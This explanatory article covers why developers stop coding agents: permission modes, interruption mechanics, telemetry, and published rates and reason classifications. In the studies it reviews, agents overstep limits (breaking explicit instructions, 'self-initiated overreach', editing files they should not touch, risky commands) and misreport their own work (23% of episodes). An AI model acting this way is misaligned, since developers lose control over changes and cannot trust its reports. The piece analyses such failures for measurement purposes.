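# Why developers interrupt, redirect or abandon coding agent runs

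## How a coding agent works and the ways a developer can stop it

A coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands in a loop. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug in a checkout page, and the agent works on the project's files, sometimes for dozens of steps, until it has a result to report. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor are all coding agents. Developers often stop an agent before it has finished, for various reasons. The controls they use differ in how they leave the files, the conversation the agent works from, and any commands still running on the machine. What a stop can show about the agent therefore depends first on what the developer did.

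### The agent loop

A language model by itself can only produce text. The software around it, which Anthropic calls the harness, supplies file access, a shell for running commands, a permission check, and the loop that connects one action to the next. The harness sends the model its context, which consists of the developer's message, the conversation so far, the files the model has read, the output of earlier commands, and any standing instructions for the project. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as reading a file or running the tests. The harness performs the action and adds the result to the context, and the model uses the updated context to produce its next call. The cycle ends when the model replies to the developer without a tool call.

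Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Because the check comes after the edit, an agent can make a faulty edit and repair it two calls later, once a test has failed. The files in the middle of a run are therefore a poor guide to what the agent would have delivered if it had finished.

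A turn is the agent's work from a developer's message until the agent finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the developer. Usually the agent decides when a turn ends. In Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, a turn ends when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context, and the developer then checks the work and writes the next message. A session is a continuous record of turns. Anthropic's *Claude Code cheatsheet* defines it as the period from launching the program to exiting it, but a developer can reopen a session later, and Claude Code then appends new messages under the old session ID. A run is the agent's work on one task, whether that takes one turn or several.

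Developers use these agents either from a terminal (CLI agents) or inside a code editor (IDE agents). In Claude Code the loop is the same in both, but they differ in how much of the work the developer sees and how finely she can reject it. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the editor case with Cursor. A developer pastes in a bug report from GitHub; the agent searches the code, describes the problem and attempts a fix, then adds and runs a unit test when prompted. While reviewing the changes, the developer sees that the agent has wrongly altered one function call, rejects that part alone, and moves on to the five remaining changes. In a terminal the developer is more likely to read a list of differences afterwards and undo changes through Git, the version-control system. Some editor sessions also lack buttons for keeping or undoing each change. According to Microsoft's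 *Review and revert agent changes*, this is the case when VS Code, Microsoft's editor, runs the Claude or Codex harness, and the developer compares saved changes instead.

### Approval prompts, auto-approve and plan mode

The harness shows an approval prompt before some tool calls and waits for an answer. In Claude Code's Manual mode, editing a file or running a shell command requires permission, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. Permission is not needed for reading and searching inside the project or for a built-in set of read-only shell commands.

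Answering prompts is tedious over a long task, so these products also offer auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking. Claude Code has several levels of auto-approval. With "accept edits" on, the agent edits files and runs simple file commands (moving, copying, deleting) inside the project without asking, but still asks before running other commands. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews most of the riskier actions and blocks those that, for example, go beyond the request. Bypass mode removes nearly all prompts and checks. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new terminal and VS Code sessions currently start in auto mode by default unless a setting or account restriction changes this. Manual prompts return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also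 describes this fallback.

Codex's default mode is also named Auto, but it limits the agent by location. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, the agent may read, edit and run commands within the working directory, but must ask before it touches anything outside that directory or uses the network. Someone who knows only that a session ran "in auto" therefore knows little about what the developer had a chance to refuse. In Claude Code's auto mode, she may have seen hardly any prompts, so a session without refusals doesn't show that she would have consented to everything in it. That mode also nudges the agent to continue without pausing to ask clarification questions, which removes some of the points at which a turn would otherwise have ended.

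In plan mode, the agent writes a plan for the developer to approve before it edits the source code. It reads files and runs commands to explore, then proposes changes. In Claude Code, the developer can then approve the plan and let the agent proceed in auto mode, approve it and review each edit individually, or keep planning and say what to change. She can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. If she sends the plan back, she loses the time spent exploring but has no source code edits to clean up.

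### One session, six turns

Suppose a developer runs a terminal agent on a billing application. The agent can edit files without asking but needs approval for most shell commands. In this hypothetical session, the agent behaves as Claude Code does, except where another product is mentioned.

The developer first asks why invoices issued in the evening carry the next day's date. The agent searches, reads four files and answers that the server stamps invoices in Coordinated Universal Time. This answer ends the first turn without the developer stopping it.

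In the second, she asks for a fix. The agent edits the invoice module, then requests permission to install a date library. She refuses the tool call and says the standard library is enough. This is a redirection, in which the developer changes the agent's approach or goal and lets it continue. The installation never ran, so it left nothing to undo, and the earlier edit stays on disk. Her objection is added to the agent's context. GitHub lists giving feedback when rejecting a permission request as one way to steer Copilot CLI, its terminal agent. A refusal doesn't always end the agent's turn. For example, Claude Code shows one prompt the first time an agent in auto mode tries to read outside the project, and Anthropic specifies that the agent keeps working whatever the developer answers.

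The agent rewrites its fix and asks to run the tests. The developer agrees, sees that it has started the entire suite, including forty minutes of browser tests, and presses Escape. This is an interruption, because she halts the agent before its turn is over. Escape cancels the running tool call, in this case the test command, and the agent waits for instructions. The conversation so far stays in context and the edits stay in the files. According to the shortcut table in Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, the agent "keeps the work done so far".

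Escape does not stop a command running in the background, because the harness returns a task ID as soon as the command starts, which leaves no running tool call to cancel. The agent can then take new prompts while the command continues. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, when an ordinary command reaches its time limit, Claude Code normally moves it to the background and lets it run. A developer could easily miss this change and may well believe she has stopped a command that is still running.

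Her next message, "run only the invoice tests", opens the third turn. One test fails. The agent traces the failure to a date formatter that other parts of the application share, and starts to edit it. She types a message telling it to leave the formatter alone because the export uses it, and presses Enter without stopping the run. This also redirects the agent, but with a delay. GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, which covers the toolkit for building on Copilot, explains that the software queues such a message and inserts it before the next request to the model within the current turn. Claude Code likewise passes the message on once the tool calls in progress have finished. By then the edit to the formatter, which needed no approval, is on disk, and her message can only affect what the agent does next. Microsoft's *Get an agent back on track* warns that in VS Code, too, neither steering nor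 stopping undoes completed actions.

Products differ in how they handle a message sent mid-run, and even in what the Enter key does. The VS Code entries below use the definitions in Microsoft's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* and its newer recovery guide.

| Product | What the developer does | When the message reaches the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Enter | After the tool calls in progress, in the same turn; if the turn ends first, straight afterwards |
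| Claude Code | Ctrl+Enter | Without waiting; work that can move to the background does so, otherwise the key interrupts the turn |
| Codex CLI | Enter | In the current turn |
| Codex CLI | Tab | In the next turn |
| Copilot CLI | Sends any message | During the current task; there is no separate queue |
| VS Code | Add to Queue | After the current response finishes |
| VS Code | Steer with Message | After the active tool call; the agent drops the rest of its response |
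| VS Code | Stop and Send | At once; VS Code cancels the current request |

The third turn ends with a report that the invoice tests pass. The developer then opens the formatter in her editor and restores the old lines herself. This is a takeover (the developer reverts, repairs or finishes the work by hand), here of a single edit. Because she makes the change outside the conversation, the conversation still contains the agent's version of the file. Claude Code partly addresses this by adding a note to the context when a file the agent has read changes on disk, so the agent can learn that the formatter is different. Her earlier message explains why she changed it. Without that message, the agent would have had to infer the reason from the change alone.

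She could have used the product's own undo. Claude Code saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the files it edits, at each prompt. Pressing Escape twice with an empty input box opens a menu from which she can restore the files, the conversation, or both. Restoring only the files leaves a conversation that describes edits that no longer exist, while restoring only the conversation leaves the edits on disk but removes the agent's record of making them. According to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, which covers agents built on the same software, restoring files deletes those the agent created and returns those it modified to their earlier content. Checkpoints cover only changes the agent makes with its editing tools, so a file it altered through a shell command stays altered. Anthropic notes that they normally miss edits made by hand as well.

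VS Code's Undo button reverts pending edits but keeps the conversation, while Restore Checkpoint rolls back the files and removes later turns from the conversation. Neither reverses the effects of terminal commands. Microsoft's pages disagree on whether pending edits are saved to disk before the developer accepts them. According to the newer page, which is the one to follow, they are, so a test run uses the changed code. OpenAI refers Codex users to their usual Git workflow for undoing changes.

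After the formatter is restored, she starts the fourth turn by writing that the printed invoice still shows the wrong date. This is pushback, a message that corrects or rejects the work or reports that it fails, usually after a turn has ended. No command is running for her to cancel, and all the edits stay in place. The agent finds a second date conversion in the print template and fixes it.

The developer asks for a regression test, and the agent asks which time zone to use. That question ends the fifth turn without the developer stopping anything. She answers, and in the sixth turn the agent writes the test, runs it, starts a local server in the background so she can look at the page, and reports. She looks at the page, then presses Ctrl+D to close the session.

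Closing the program leaves the edits on disk and the transcript in a local file, so the developer can resume the session later. The background server stops when the program exits, unless she moves the whole session to the background instead. A run counts as abandoned if she drops it and keeps none of its output, or if she closes the resulting pull request (a proposal to merge the changes into the project) unmerged. The transcript looks the same whether she commits the fix, which is an ordinary ending, or discards every change through Git and doesn't return to the task, which is abandonment. Ctrl+C has different effects in different agents. It cancels the current input or response in Claude Code and, according to xAI's *Keyboard Shortcuts*, cancels the turn in xAI's terminal agent, whereas OpenAI gives it as the way to close a Codex session.

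### Why an interruption and a complaint are different evidence

The Escape in the second turn and the complaint that opened the fourth both express dissatisfaction, but they should be counted separately.

A developer who interrupts a coding agent stops the run before seeing its result. She acts on a prediction, such as that the tests will take too long or that an edit is heading somewhere bad. She may be right, or the agent might have noticed the problem at the next test, but the session can no longer show which. The timing of the interruption is still informative because it occurs at a particular tool call and the steps before it are on record, although whatever bothered her may have happened earlier.

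Pushback comes after the developer has seen a result. By then the agent has decided to end its turn and has had the chance to check its work, so an accurate complaint identifies a fault that remained despite that chance. The complaint is weaker evidence of where the fault arose, which might be thirty tool calls earlier. Pushback also depends on how closely the developer looked, so silence after a turn can mean that the work was good or that she never opened the changed files.

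If a turn ends while a correction is still queued, Claude Code sends the correction immediately. The correction then appears in the conversation where pushback would, which makes the two hard to distinguish, even though the developer wrote it before there was any result to object to. Developers can also interrupt only while they are watching. A developer who leaves an agent running in auto mode can only push back after returning, even if the run went wrong early.

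## Finding and counting stops in session records

Before anyone can explain why a developer stopped a coding agent, they have to find the stop, and the usual records capture some kinds of stop much better than others. Product telemetry is the stream of events, such as the start of a tool call or the answer to an approval prompt, that an agent's software sends to the vendor or the developer's employer. It can cover millions of sessions but often omits what people wrote. Transcripts keep the whole conversation, but the public ones come only from developers willing to publish theirs.

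The developer in the billing session described earlier stepped in five times. An analyst would find anywhere from none to nearly all of these interventions, depending on the record.

### What telemetry catches

Companies that use Claude Code can export its telemetry to their own systems. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the events, including a "tool decision" event for each permission decision. This event records the tool's name, the outcome (accept or reject) and the source of the decision. The source matters because the software makes many of these decisions itself. For example, a deny rule in a settings file produces a rejection even though nobody stopped anything. In an ordinary terminal session, two source values indicate a rejection by the developer, one for answering "No" and one for dismissing the prompt without an answer.

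The refused installation in the billing session would appear as a "No", but the developer's press of Escape would not be listed among the rejections because she had already approved the test command she halted. An analyst who counts only rejected tool calls therefore misses interruptions of commands that were already running, which are the ones most likely to matter when a developer has auto-approve on.

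The labels have also changed meaning. In sessions that run through Anthropic's developer kit or without a terminal interface, Claude Code used to report a "No" when a pending permission request was interrupted or failed for technical reasons. Since version 2.1.216, it has reported the interruption as a dismissed prompt and the failure as an automatic decision. The number of refusals recorded in such sessions could therefore drop on the day of the upgrade even if developers behaved the same way as before.

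By default the export omits the text of prompts and the arguments of tool calls, so an analyst may see that a developer refused a shell command without seeing which one. Before counting refusals, the analyst also needs to know whether the developer had any permission prompts to refuse. A separate event that records each change of permission mode helps establish this.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar event. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) shows how to extract the shell commands that a user, rather than a rule, approved, and recommends keeping a random 10% of telemetry for routine monitoring. A sample that size can be enough to estimate a rate, but it will usually not include the particular stop somebody wants to explain.

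Vendors' own telemetry is much larger but can show just as little about stops. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions by 3.2 million users of Visual Studio and VS Code from the first week of June 2026. Their data include timestamps, token counts, tool names and whether each tool call succeeded, but no prompts, model output or tool arguments. They define a turn as the user's prompt and everything the agent then does on its own, ending with a call to the model. A turn that a developer cuts off during a test run doesn't end with a model call, and the definition has no separate category for it.

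Timestamps alone can't show whether a developer stopped a turn. SyFI publishes a collection of Claude and Codex traces and reconstructs each turn from the times of its events, starting at the user's message and ending at the agent's last recorded output before the next user message. A turn that a developer halted after ninety seconds therefore looks the same as one that finished in ninety seconds. The data released with *TraceLab* (2026), which also covers Claude and Codex sessions, has character counts in place of the messages, so it doesn't show pushback either.

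### What transcripts catch

Claude Code transcripts mark an interruption with a fixed line of text, so a script can find it without judging what the developer meant. Pushback has no such marker, so a person or a model has to read the message and decide whether "the header is still blue" is a complaint or a remark.

A count of interruption markers also leaves out corrections that a developer types while the agent works, like the one about the date formatter, because these redirect the run without interrupting it.

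Calculating a rate per turn requires a count of the turns people start. Counting every message with the role "user" in the raw logs gives too high a number, because the harness also sends messages under that role, including reminders and instructions for particular skills. In the sessions behind *TraceDance* (2026), people wrote only 74.8% of the "user" messages in Claude Code and 30.8% of those in OpenClaw, another agent. If 4.5% of the turns that people start end in an interruption, an analyst who counts every "user" message in logs like these would report about 3.4% for Claude Code and about 1.4% for an agent with OpenClaw's mix.

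### Anthropic's figures on experience

The best-known interruption rates come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which was published on 18 February 2026 and covers late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could link requests in Claude Code, its own product, into whole sessions. To compare users with different amounts of experience, the researchers took the interactive sessions of everyone who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and sorted them by how many previous sessions the user had.

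Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. These figures count interruptions during a run and exclude complaints made after a turn has ended. Full auto-approve, in which the agent runs without any manual approval, rose from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by the 750th session. The interruption rates are shares of turns and the auto-approve rates are shares of sessions, so they can't be compared directly.

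People who trust the agent enough to switch off the approval prompts also stop it nearly twice as often. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little left to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

In the billing session, a developer with prompts on can refuse the forty-minute browser test suite before it starts, if she reads the command carefully. With auto-approve on, she first learns of the suite when it is already running, and the natural way to stop it is to press Escape. Her objection is the same in both cases, but the first is recorded as a refusal and the second as an interruption. If enough developers switch from prompts to auto-approve, the interruption rate rises even though the agent makes no more mistakes and the developers are no more demanding.

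This is plausible, but the published curves don't test it directly because they plot auto-approve and interruptions separately against experience. A direct test would compare the same people's interruption rates in sessions with and without auto-approve. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also mentions that the product defaulted to manual approval at the time, which pushed newcomers towards approval prompts whatever they preferred.

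Another concern is that only very heavy users reach 750 sessions. An account opened after 19 September had at most five months before the study came out, so reaching 750 meant averaging about five sessions a day or more. These users may have interrupted often from their first week, in which case part of the rise reflects differences between people rather than learning. Checking this would require following the same users over time.

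The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, which is a large effect when comparing groups. A team that interrupts twice as often as another may have a worse agent, or it may just have used the same agent for longer. Experience can also skew comparisons over time. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and that many newcomers could lower the overall rate by themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reads the figures as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", which is fair in absolute terms, since even they leave about 91 turns in 100 uninterrupted.

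If Anthropic's explanation is right, newcomers should now interrupt more often than the 5% rate of early 2026, because auto mode is the usual default and fewer of them see a permission prompt before the agent acts.

### SWE-chat's figures from public transcripts

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects coding agent sessions from developers who have turned on a logging tool in public repositories. The tool, made by the company Entire.io, saves a developer's sessions in her code repository and links them to the code she commits. The September 2026 release holds almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts, from 589 users and 707 repositories. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

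The dataset includes Codex, Cursor, Copilot's terminal agent and several others, but the rates below cover only Claude Code, which supplies about 69% of the sessions. The researchers restricted them to allow a comparison with Anthropic. Developers interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%. One or the other happened in 50.2%.

The first two figures add up exactly to the third because the researchers looked for pushback only among prompts that were not interruptions. The abstract calls the combined 50% pushback, which is easy to misquote. The 4.5% are runs that developers halted, and the 45.7% are complaints and corrections made after the agent had finished its turn. The second kind is about ten times as common, so any claim about "half of all turns" is mostly about what developers wrote afterwards.

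Figures from the April 2026 release are still in circulation, but the September rates should replace them. The April release had less than a third as many sessions, from 205 repositories, and 85% of its sessions came from Claude Code. A trend line between the two releases would partly reflect the change in who was contributing. Within the September data, the rates were fairly stable from January to September, and the interruption rate varied only from 3.5% to 5.2% between sessions in which the agent wrote none, some or nearly all of the committed code.

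The 4.5% includes interruptions of runs that were not going wrong. Baumann and colleagues looked at the last tool call before each interruption in the dataset. In 14.7% of cases, it was the call an agent uses to submit its plan and leave plan mode, although such calls make up only 0.1% of all tool calls. So perhaps one interruption in seven comes from a developer rejecting a plan, which does not indicate that the agent ignored the developer.

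The pushback figure is less certain than the interruption figure because it depends on an LLM judge, a language model that labels each prompt according to a written codebook. Two of the researchers independently labelled 90 prompts and agreed on whether 85 of them were pushback. The small model they chose for the full dataset agreed with the final human labels on 79 of 100 prompts. A larger model agreed on 83, but it would have had to read the whole preceding conversation for each prompt, which was too expensive.

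The 45.7% pushback rate is more safely read as "somewhere near half", because the method isn't accurate enough to support a decimal place. If the judge is wrong about 21 in every 100 prompts and all those errors run in one direction, the true rate could be as low as about 25% or as high as about 67%. The errors surely don't all run in one direction, so the real uncertainty is smaller. The rate also doesn't measure how often the agent was at fault, because the codebook counts a developer's change of mind as a correction.

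SWE-chat's interruption rate is lower than even that of Anthropic's newcomers, which is a bit puzzling. Developers who publish their agent logs through a new tool are presumably not beginners, so one would expect a rate closer to 9%. Missing sessions may explain part of the gap, because a developer who throws away all of the agent's work never commits the log. Turns in SWE-chat are also shorter, with a median of about 20 seconds against Anthropic's 45, which leaves less time to press Escape. The two teams may also have divided their logs into turns differently. Until someone applies one method to both datasets, the gap is not evidence that developers became more patient during 2026.

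### From turns to sessions

An interruption rate of 4.5% per turn can mean that most long sessions are interrupted at least once. If each turn has a probability *p* of interruption, independently of the others, the chance of at least one interruption in *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 4.5%, this is 1 − 0.955^5, or about 21%, for a session of 5 turns, and about 84% for a session of 40 turns.

The table shows this calculation for SWE-chat's rate and both of Anthropic's. The last column shows an invented population with the same average as SWE-chat, in which half the sessions have no risk of interruption and the other half have a 9% risk per turn.

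| Turns in the session | 4.5% per turn | 5% per turn | 9% per turn | Half the sessions at 0%, half at 9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 13% | 14% | 25% | 12% |
| 5 | 21% | 23% | 38% | 19% |
| 15 | 50% | 54% | 76% | 38% |
| 40 | 84% | 87% | 98% | 49% |

How the risk is spread across sessions makes little difference in short sessions but a large difference in sessions of 40 turns. The average risk per turn is 4.5% in both the second column and the last, but the chance of an interruption in 40 turns falls from 84% to 49%. This is because all the interruptions in the invented population occur in half of the sessions.

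Real sessions surely fall somewhere in between, because the turns in a session are not independent. They normally come from one developer, and some developers interrupt more than others, as Anthropic's figures show. They also tend to share a task, and Baumann and colleagues found that prompts asking the agent to write code drew more interruptions and more pushback than prompts asking it to explain or test code. Pushback reached 74% among prompts about visual interfaces.

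One interruption can also lead to another. In an example from SWE-chat, a developer asked for an update to a README file, and the agent began to run installation commands instead. The developer interrupted and repeated the request word for word, which added a turn to the session. If the agent had misread the request again, the same cause would have led to a second interruption. Other interruptions end the session before the agent has delivered anything useful, a common pattern among the 50 sessions that SWE-chat's LLM judge rated least successful.

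The 21% and 84% figures assume that interruptions fall at random. As long as sessions of a given length still average 4.5% per turn, differences between those sessions can only lower the figures. When the logs are available, counting the sessions with at least one interruption is better than using the formula.

### Choosing the denominator

Interruptions per turn are easy to count, but this rate treats long and short turns equally. A developer can only interrupt while the agent is working, so a forty-minute turn offers far more opportunity than a twenty-second one. Interruptions per hour of agent work would be a fairer way to compare two agents whose turns differ in length. Pushback responds to a finished turn, so interrupted turns can be left out of its denominator, which raises SWE-chat's pushback rate from 45.7% to roughly 48%.

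Interruption rates per session depend on session length, which varies a lot between products and datasets. Liu and colleagues found a median of 3 turns per Copilot session and a mean of 6.1. The mean in *TraceLab* was more than 9, and SWE-chat's totals imply a mean of about 13. Even if developers interrupted all these agents equally often per turn, the share of sessions with an interruption would differ widely.

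The choice of measure can reverse the direction of a trend. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, whereas the interruption rate among customers rises from 5% to 9% of turns. Both can be true because the first figure follows one company's staff over time and counts per session, while the second compares customers by experience and counts per turn.

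Some studies use larger units, such as the pull request. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests by Copilot's cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers, and found at least one human intervention in 42% of them. An intervention here is a comment that tags Copilot, which starts it working again. These comments are sent between runs, so they are closer to pushback than to interruption, and some merely ask for a further small change. The absence of a comment doesn't show satisfaction either, since developers closed 38% of the pull requests without an intervention and never merged them.

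*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, counts episodes of misalignment. Two episodes are distinct if they involve different broken constraints, different defects or different corrections by the developer. Three complaints about one bug can therefore count as one episode, and one message about two bugs can count as two. Surveys count people instead, and in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% of developers reported that they intervene because the agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way. This is compatible with an interruption rate of 4.5% of turns, because a developer who steps in for that reason once a month can give the same survey answer as one who does it every hour.

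### Other products

No interruption or cancellation rate for Copilot, Cursor or Codex appears to be public as of October 2026. Liu and colleagues describe Copilot use on a huge scale but analyze the load on servers, and Sohail and colleagues instead count comments on pull requests. Vaughan describes a Codex event that would let a company measure how its own developers answer approval prompts, but gives no rates.

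SWE-chat is probably the easiest source for a first comparison, because it already holds transcripts from Codex, Cursor and Copilot's terminal agent. Researchers would first have to check whether and how each product's logs mark interruptions. Otherwise, users would seem never to stop an agent whose logs don't mark them.

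## Assigning a reason to each stop

The record of a stop seldom includes the developer's reason. She can press Escape without explaining why, and a message such as "no, not like that" explains little. Somebody has to work out the reason afterwards, from the rest of the session or by asking her.

One developer in SWE-chat asked her agent to update a README, but it began running installation commands instead. She interrupted it and repeated her request word for word. The agent may have misunderstood the request or ignored it, or it may have been testing the installation steps before describing them, which would have been reasonable. Her second message is consistent with all three explanations.

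An analyst can choose from four published classifications to give this stop a reason. They sort different things, and in three of them a language model assigns the label.

| Source | What gets a reason | When the developer steps in | Who picks the reason | Reasons and shares | Published check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code | Mid-run | Claude, from the session | Missing context or corrections 32%; slow, hanging or excessive 17%; enough help received 7%; developer wants to take the next step 7%; changed requirements 5% | No accuracy figure in the post |
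| Baumann and colleagues | Prompts that are not interruptions | Usually after a turn | A small LLM judge | Correction, rejection, failure report; together 45.7% of Claude Code turns | Judge chose the right label for 67 of 100 prompts |
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | 16,118 episodes from 20,574 sessions | Whenever she objects in the chat, usually after a turn | GPT-5.4 as LLM judge | Explicit instruction broken 38%; intent misread 27%; own work misreported 23%; faulty code 18%; others less | Judge accuracy 0.84 for symptoms, 0.72 for causes |
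| *From Delegation to Action Approval* | 203 developers | Mostly mid-run | The developer, from a list | Misunderstood task or wrong direction 65%; wrong or overcomplicated approach 54%; more changed than requested 51%; about to modify files it should not touch 35%; risky command 34% | Pilot and screening of responses; no comparison with logs |

### Reasons for an interruption

Anthropic derived its categories from the data, without a preset list, so they include reasons that someone looking for agent failures might never have thought of, such as a developer stopping the agent because she has already had enough help. Claude examined each interruption together with the session around it, and similar reasons were grouped into clusters. The researchers then merged some closely related clusters by hand and edited their names.

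The clusters, however, have loose boundaries. The largest, at 32%, covers interruptions "to provide missing technical context or corrections". This includes interruptions by a developer who forgot to mention which database the project uses and by one whose agent edited the wrong file. The first problem is arguably the developer's fault and the second is the agent's, so a team can't tell from the 32% how often the agent was at fault. The 17% for "slow, hanging, or excessive" has the same problem, since the label could cover both a stalled connection and an agent that keeps rereading the same files.

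The five published clusters add up to 68%. Anthropic notes that they are not exhaustive, so the other 32% of interruptions, as many as in the largest cluster, have no published reason. If the list shows the five largest clusters, none of the missing ones can be much above 5%, so the remainder must include at least six more clusters or many interruptions that Claude couldn't explain. Dangerous commands, for example, don't appear in any of the five, but they could still account for a few percent of the sample, which would be thousands of interruptions.

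The README stop probably belongs in the 32% cluster, because repeating a request is a kind of correction, although the developer supplied no new context. "Excessive" would also fit if Claude classified the installation as unnecessary work. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions to settle such cases, but they validated their classifications against internal data where they could. The shares are reliable enough to show that slowness is a common reason and a change of requirements a less common one, but a difference of two or three percentage points between clusters means little.

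Baumann and colleagues don't give interruptions a reason at all, since their three labels apply only to other prompts.

### Reasons for a complaint

SWE-chat's labels describe how the developer reacted. In a correction, she supplies missing information, clears up a misunderstanding or changes direction. In a rejection, she refuses or reverts the work without saying what she wants instead. In a failure report, she says that something doesn't work. "I get a 404 now" is a failure report whether the agent misread the request, called the wrong address or forgot to start the server, so the label doesn't show what the agent did wrong.

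The labels are also hard to assign. The two human annotators agreed on 80 of 90 prompts when choosing between the three types of pushback and none. The judge that labelled the full dataset matched the final human labels on only 67 of 100, compared with 79 when it only had to recognise pushback. This is a reason to use the combined rate rather than the split between the three types.

In the README case, the interruption gets no label, and the developer's repeated request gets one only if the software treats it as a separate prompt. Under the codebook, clearing up a misunderstanding is a correction, but the judge should lean towards "no pushback" when a prompt reads like a standalone next step without a negative reaction. A request repeated word for word reads that way to anyone who doesn't compare it with the earlier message.

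*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* describes the agent's side in more detail. It analyzes episodes, each of which is one breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. Researchers at Notre Dame, Vanderbilt and Google took 14,789 sessions from public repositories whose developers had used a tool called SpecStory to export their chats, and added 5,785 from SWE-chat's April release. More than a quarter of the sessions come from SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Nearly 60% of the sessions come from IDE agents, and for 44% the export doesn't identify which agent the developer used.

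GPT-5.4 first read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3. The software kept the developer's messages in full but cut the middle out of long agent turns. For every breakdown, the model wrote a short description and attached quotations with their turn numbers. The researchers instructed it to record only what the developer had objected to and to leave out doubtful cases. After they dropped low-confidence records, 29,896 remained.

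Many of these records were still wrong. In a second pass, GPT-5.4 judged whether each record's quotations supported its claim, and kept 16,118 records, or 53.9%. In 36% of the rejected records, the claim was that the agent had not done something, but the edit or command might have been missing from the chat log. Another 39% contained criticism of conduct to which the developer had not visibly objected.

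The filter discards almost half of the records it receives, and some of those might be good. To test this, the researchers removed the list of rejection categories from the filter's instructions, and the share of records it kept rose from 56% to 74%. They read 30 of the newly admitted records and found that 27 were false positives, so the version with the list seems better.

Two people then reviewed 200 of the surviving records and accepted 93% as genuine. At that rate, about 1,100 of the 16,118 episodes are probably not real breakdowns. The evidence on missed episodes is more limited, with annotators rating the software's coverage of 30 sessions at 1.77 on a scale where 2 means it found every valid episode.

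The README stop would probably pass the first step, since the instructions mention restating a request as a form of correction. It is less certain to pass the second. If the record's evidence were two identical requests with installation commands between them, a strict reader could conclude that the developer never objected and reject the record as an unrequested action without pushback.

### Symptoms and causes

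Each remaining episode received labels on four axes. The symptom is what the agent did wrong, and the cause is why. The outcome is how much damage the agent did and where, and the resolution is whether anyone fixed the problem and, if so, who. An episode can have several symptoms and up to two causes.

In one published episode, a developer asked an agent to deploy her latest code. The agent joined two commands with "&&", which her version of PowerShell, a Windows command shell, doesn't accept. She gave the agent the error message, and it ran the commands separately. The judge labeled the symptom an operational error and the outcome lost effort but no damage, and recorded that the agent resolved the problem after pushback.

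These labels are easy to accept, but the choice of cause is odd. The judge chose "default-driven override", which the codebook reserves for an agent that follows its usual habits against a preference the developer has stated. She had stated none in the quoted messages. "Premature action", for an agent that acts before looking at the current state of the project, seems to fit at least as well, though that definition doesn't mention the shell either.

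The validation shows that such doubts are common. Two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes and chose exactly the same symptoms for 79 of them, but the same causes for only 65. After they settled their differences, the judge matched the agreed labels in 84% of cases for symptoms and 72% for causes. Its agreement was lowest on the severity of damage (64%) and highest on whether the log showed a resolution (96%). The results for the location of the damage (86%) and the person or agent who resolved the episode (88%) are based on only 29 and 34 suitable episodes, respectively.

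The most common causes also explain less than their names suggest. "Instruction-following failure", at 36%, means that the agent didn't follow a clear instruction and the log doesn't show why. Another 27% are labeled "cannot determine". The log therefore gives no explanation for roughly six in ten episodes. Symptoms are a better basis for ranking reasons because they require less guessing about what happened inside the agent.

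At least two of the codebook's symptoms plausibly fit the README stop. The developer had given a literal instruction and the agent did something else, which is a "developer constraint violation". The agent had also acted on something she hadn't requested, which is "self-initiated overreach" if her interruption counts as an objection. A third label, "misread developer intent", would apply if her request left room for interpretation, as a request to update a README that should cover installation might. The cause would most likely be "instruction-following failure", for lack of anything more specific. If an installation had finished before she pressed Escape, the outcome might include a change to her machine as well as the lost time.

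### Asking the developer

A developer presumably knows why she stopped the agent. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, researchers at North Carolina State University and the University of Oklahoma asked developers to select one or more reasons for intervening from a list. The list included excessive use of time or budget and repeated unsuccessful actions, but the study doesn't report what share of respondents selected each.

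The researchers collected responses in August and September 2026. They first recruited through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, then used Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, to reach developers outside North America. They kept 203 of 583 submissions. They removed 122 for duplication, failed attention checks and similar problems. They removed another 251 from the social media channel because the respondents had finished in under 13 minutes, when the survey was designed to take 20 to 30. They removed the last seven by hand, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

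That is a lot of bad data for a paid online survey, and the screening may have removed some honest fast readers and missed some careful fake respondents. However, the time limit removed no Prolific participants, and the main results pointed in the same direction in both groups.

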